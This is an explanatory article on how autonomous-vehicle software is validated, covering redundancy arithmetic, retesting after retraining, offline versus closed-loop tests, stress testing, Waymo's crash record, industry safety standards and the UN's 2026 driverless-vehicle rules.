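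Changing the planner weakens the closed-loop evidence gathered with the old one, even if it covers a million safe hours. Suppose the old planner followed other cars at 40 metres and the new one follows at 25. Recordings of the old planner show how drivers cut into a 40-metre gap, but not how they behave around a 25-metre one.

The division isn't as clean as Mobileye suggests, because the planner also affects what the sensors detect. At 25 metres behind a lorry, a car's sensors cover less of the road ahead of the lorry than they would at 40 metres, so they may detect a pedestrian later. Recordings made at one distance don't show the view from the other. Engineers also need a way to find what perception missed, and people can't label billions of miles by hand. Even so, retesting perception on recordings mostly takes computing time, whereas testing a changed planner requires new driving or a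 simulator.

### Two sensing systems and the square root

Mobileye also expected its two separate perception systems to reduce the hours of testing needed. If each system fails p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of p², or about 10⁻⁹ an hour. Shashua concluded that engineers need only the square root of a billion hours of data, or roughly 30,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, each system needs about 95,000 hours without a failure, which is still far less than the three billion needed to test the joint rate directly.

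If a share c of one system's failures also defeats the other, perhaps because of heavy snow or a power fault, the joint rate is roughly

cp + p²

With c = 1%, as in the earlier example, this is more than 300 times the target. c would have to be less than about 1 in 31,600 to keep the shared failures alone below the target.

Engineers could try to measure c, but by the 3/n rule they would need to see about 95,000 failures of one system without the other failing at the same time. At one failure every 31,600 hours, that would take three billion hours, the same amount of driving that the second system was supposed to make unnecessary. The saving therefore comes from assuming independence. Engineers can support this assumption by using different sensors, algorithms and power supplies, but they can't confirm it with a short test.

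The calculation can also be wrong when the systems share no fault. Suppose both systems fail only in the worst 1% of hours, such as those with heavy rain, and each has a failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻³ per hour then. Even if their failures are independent within those hours, the probability that both fail in any one of them is about 10⁻⁵. Averaged over all driving, the probability is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 100 times the target.

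A second system is still very useful. If the two systems share 1% of their failures, the pair fails about 100 times less often than either alone, and the car can keep driving if one breaks down. But the arithmetic doesn't justify claiming a rate of one failure per billion hours after 30,000 hours of testing.

### Retesting after retraining or editing

When engineers change a planner, they can reuse some of the old evidence by running the new version on existing recordings. As long as it issues the same commands as the old version, the drive would have gone the same way, so the recording counts as evidence for both versions. They need a simulator from the first command that differs.

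Evidence from recorded drives is easier to reuse after a small edit to written rules than after retraining a network. Suppose a company has a million hours of recordings, and a new rule for construction zones changes the car's command at 2,000 moments. Engineers can simulate what follows each of those moments and keep the rest of the evidence. Retraining a network usually changes every output slightly, so a strict comparison finds a difference at the first decision. Engineers can ignore differences below some limit, such as 0.05 m/s² of acceleration, but small differences can add up over a drive.

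Some edits to classical planners spread just as widely. In a planner that optimises 60 continuous numbers, changing a cost weight shifts nearly every plan a little. But PDM-Closed chooses among 15 candidate plans, so the same edit affects the drive only where it changes that choice.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New rule in a classical planner | Recorded drives, up to the first changed command | Simulation from each change, and a search for conflicts with other rules |
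| New cost weight in an optimising planner | Proofs about constraints that the edit doesn't touch | Closed-loop tests wherever plans change, possibly everywhere |
| Retrained planner | Proofs about a separate runtime check | All closed-loop tests, and any proof about the network |
| Retrained perception | Proofs that take the scene state as given | Tests on recordings, then closed-loop tests of the whole car |
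| Edited runtime check | Recorded drives, up to the first changed decision | The proof, the timing analysis and tests for false alarms |

The table works only if engineers know everything a change affects. Waymo's school-bus recall showed that they might not know, so they also need to run some tests of the whole car even after a small edit.

### Recordings compared with closed-loop tests

Retesting would take much less work if engineers could use recordings to decide which closed-loop tests to skip. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues examined this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), using three steering networks called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They generated 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator, varying the road, weather, buildings and traffic.

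In the offline test, each network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the network steered a simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The researchers had calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees would move a car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both |
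|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of the 152 disagreements, the model passed the offline test but failed the online one. In the other two, the road was too short for the car to drift far. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

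Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which engineers could trust the offline result. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found predicted agreement only 71% of the time. A bad offline result is therefore a good reason to reject a network, but a network that does well offline still needs the closed-loop test.

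These networks were weak, and they left the safe part of the lane in at least 80% of scenarios. A better network would fail less often, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. The cause of the disagreement still applies to those systems, because a test on fixed images can't show errors building up.

### Estimating failure rates in simulation

Waymo also favours closed-loop simulation over replayed recordings. Its automated critic checks tens of billions of simulated miles for bad driving, compared with millions of road miles a week.

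Engineers can't simply put simulated miles into the 3/n formula, because the simulator's mix of situations differs from the road's. They can instead estimate the failure rate for each kind of situation and combine the results:

overall failure rate = sum of (how often each situation occurs × how often the car fails in it)

Suppose a very close cut-in happens once every 100,000 hours. If the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them, these cut-ins cause less than one failure per billion hours. Engineers can show this with about 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a failure, instead of three billion hours on the road.

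The saving depends on such cut-ins happening once every 100,000 hours and on simulated drivers behaving like real ones. The simulations don't establish either, and engineers need road data to know the first. The sum also leaves out any situation that nobody has thought to include.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulations waste most of their running time on uneventful driving. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a program to make the system fail. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a sudden move by another driver, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program gets a large penalty, reduced if the system came close to failing. The program therefore earns the highest total reward by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

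For example, suppose a car crashes if the leader makes an emergency stop, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also crashes if ten radar errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The rewards are −9.2 for the stop and −23 for the errors, so the program reports the emergency stop.

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a small neural network that used camera images to steer a simulated Cessna along a taxiway. The network processed one image a second while the aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second. In 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds.

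The researchers then let the search program alter the images. For each image, a neural network verification tool found the small change in pixel brightness that moved the steering furthest to one side. The search found no failure when each pixel could change by up to 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.028, it found a case where the aircraft went more than 10 metres off the centreline in 26 steps, and with a limit of 0.040 this took 11 steps.

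The 400 good runs had therefore failed to reveal a serious weakness. However, the search gives no failure rate, and which failure counts as "most likely" depends on how engineers model the disturbances. Real puddles and skid marks aren't arranged to alter the worst possible pixels. Finding no failure at 0.027 doesn't prove that none exists, because the search tries only some of the possible sequences.

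### Do simulators match the road?

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested whether their simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real driving that needed similar steering, then compared each network's errors on the two. The average errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in 96% of pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but only 66% for Chauffeur. In all the mismatches, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images, possibly because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real ones.

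The researchers concluded that the simulated images were a reliable alternative. That conclusion seems generous, since a difference of 2.5 degrees was as large as the error that counted as a failure in their main experiment. The real recordings were also all made in sunny weather. Matching steering errors on fixed images also doesn't show that a simulated car moves like a real one or that simulated drivers react like people.

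Motional gathered more direct evidence by comparing TreeIRL with three other planners in simulation and on the road. The four performed similarly in ordinary simulated scenarios, but their takeover rates on the road differed widely. In simulated hard cut-ins, the plain trained planner came last, as it did on the road, but the one with a collision filter scored slightly higher than TreeIRL, which did best on the road. Simulation was therefore useful for finding bad planners but less reliable for ranking good ones, though the road sample was small.

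### Waymo's crash record

The most road evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice in the human figures. Both drivers' miles are in the total, so counting each collision once would make human drivers look almost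 twice as safe.

Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, which is 82% lower. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of about 8.8. Even at that limit, Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human rate.

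An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion with less data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35%, and in Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

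Both analyses suggest that much of the remaining risk comes from other drivers. Front-to-rear collisions made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. According to the IIHS paper, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. It doesn't cover snow, and a comparison with surface streets can't show how safely the cars drive on freeways. The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Even this record is short for measuring very rare failures. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in 271.3 million miles, engineers could conclude only that it happens less than once in about 90 million miles.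 At 20 mph, that is 4.5 million hours, far short of a billion hours.

### Why the record doesn't show which part works

Waymo's result reflects the whole service, including the sensors, maps, trained planner, onboard check, remote staff and the choice of where to drive. If a planner makes one dangerous proposal every 10,000 miles and a check catches 99.9% of them, the car crashes once every 10 million miles. The crash rate is the same if the planner makes one dangerous proposal every million miles and the check catches only 90% of them.

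Waymo's public data cover miles and crashes, but not how often the online check intervened, so they can't show whether offline training or online checking accounts for the safety record. Engineers could use a log of those interventions to distinguish the two. They could also replay the dangerous moments in a simulator with the check switched off, which would be unsafe to try on a public road. The public record also spans many software versions, so it doesn't measure any one of them precisely.

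Waymo uses its own safety framework and a safety case to decide whether new software is ready. It uses the crash record only afterward, to test whether those methods work.

### Safety cases and industry standards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the car approaching a stalled lorry, the main claim might be that the car always stops in time. A proof could support the part about the runtime check, and measurements could support the part about how long the check takes to run. Tests would have to support the claim that perception almost never misses a stationary lorry. The 3/n rule limits how strong that claim can be.

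Four industry standards shape such arguments. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by electrical and electronic faults, such as a failed brake controller. Developers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily a person could control it, then apply stricter methods to the more dangerous ones.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but doesn't recognise a fallen motorcyclist. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

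ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both approaches to AI components, including the choice and quality of training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, whose third edition came out in 2023, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists the topics the safety case must address but sets no minimum number of test miles.

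None of the four requires a particular kind of planner, trained or classical. ISO 26262 is easier to apply to written code, because engineers can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it but can't do that with millions of trained parameters. ISO/PAS 8800 exists largely to deal with that difference. UL 4600 calls for developers to keep the safety case up to date. When they change the system, they have to revise every claim the change affects, but they don't have to write a new case.

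### The UN rules and software updates

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, contains similar requirements for countries to adopt in their own law.

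Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. The United States isn't part of the agreement and doesn't approve vehicles in advance. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

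According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, and to monitor the cars after they go on sale. Manufacturers must also test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that both sets of rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the forum's minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance listed on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they apply that standard, and no single method would be presumed better.

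This lets manufacturers combine proofs with tests, but it leaves much to the judgment of the authority that assesses the evidence. The British delegation has pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick, calls the UN's global rules for automated vehicles "technology neutral" (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). That may change, because in October 2026 Japan proposed considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems. Its reason was that investigators may be unable to see how such a system made a decision, reproduce that decision or find the cause of an accident.

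The rules fit offline training better than learning on the road. An authority assesses a system using its description and evidence about it, but a car that adjusted its own parameters while driving would gradually become a system nobody had tested. This constrains current developers little, since they retrain their models offline and release them as updates.

The size at which an update needs a new approval is less settled. In May 2026 the drafting group still included "system updates and thresholds" in its list of future work, published by GlobalAutoRegs. In September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles amended its separate rules on software updates.

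The Netherlands proposed a different solution in October. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and the company wouldn't need a new approval for every updated model. This would suit developers who retrain often. But authorities would learn little about a particular set of parameters from auditing the process, so the company would still have to run its own tests to find any new faults caused by retraining.
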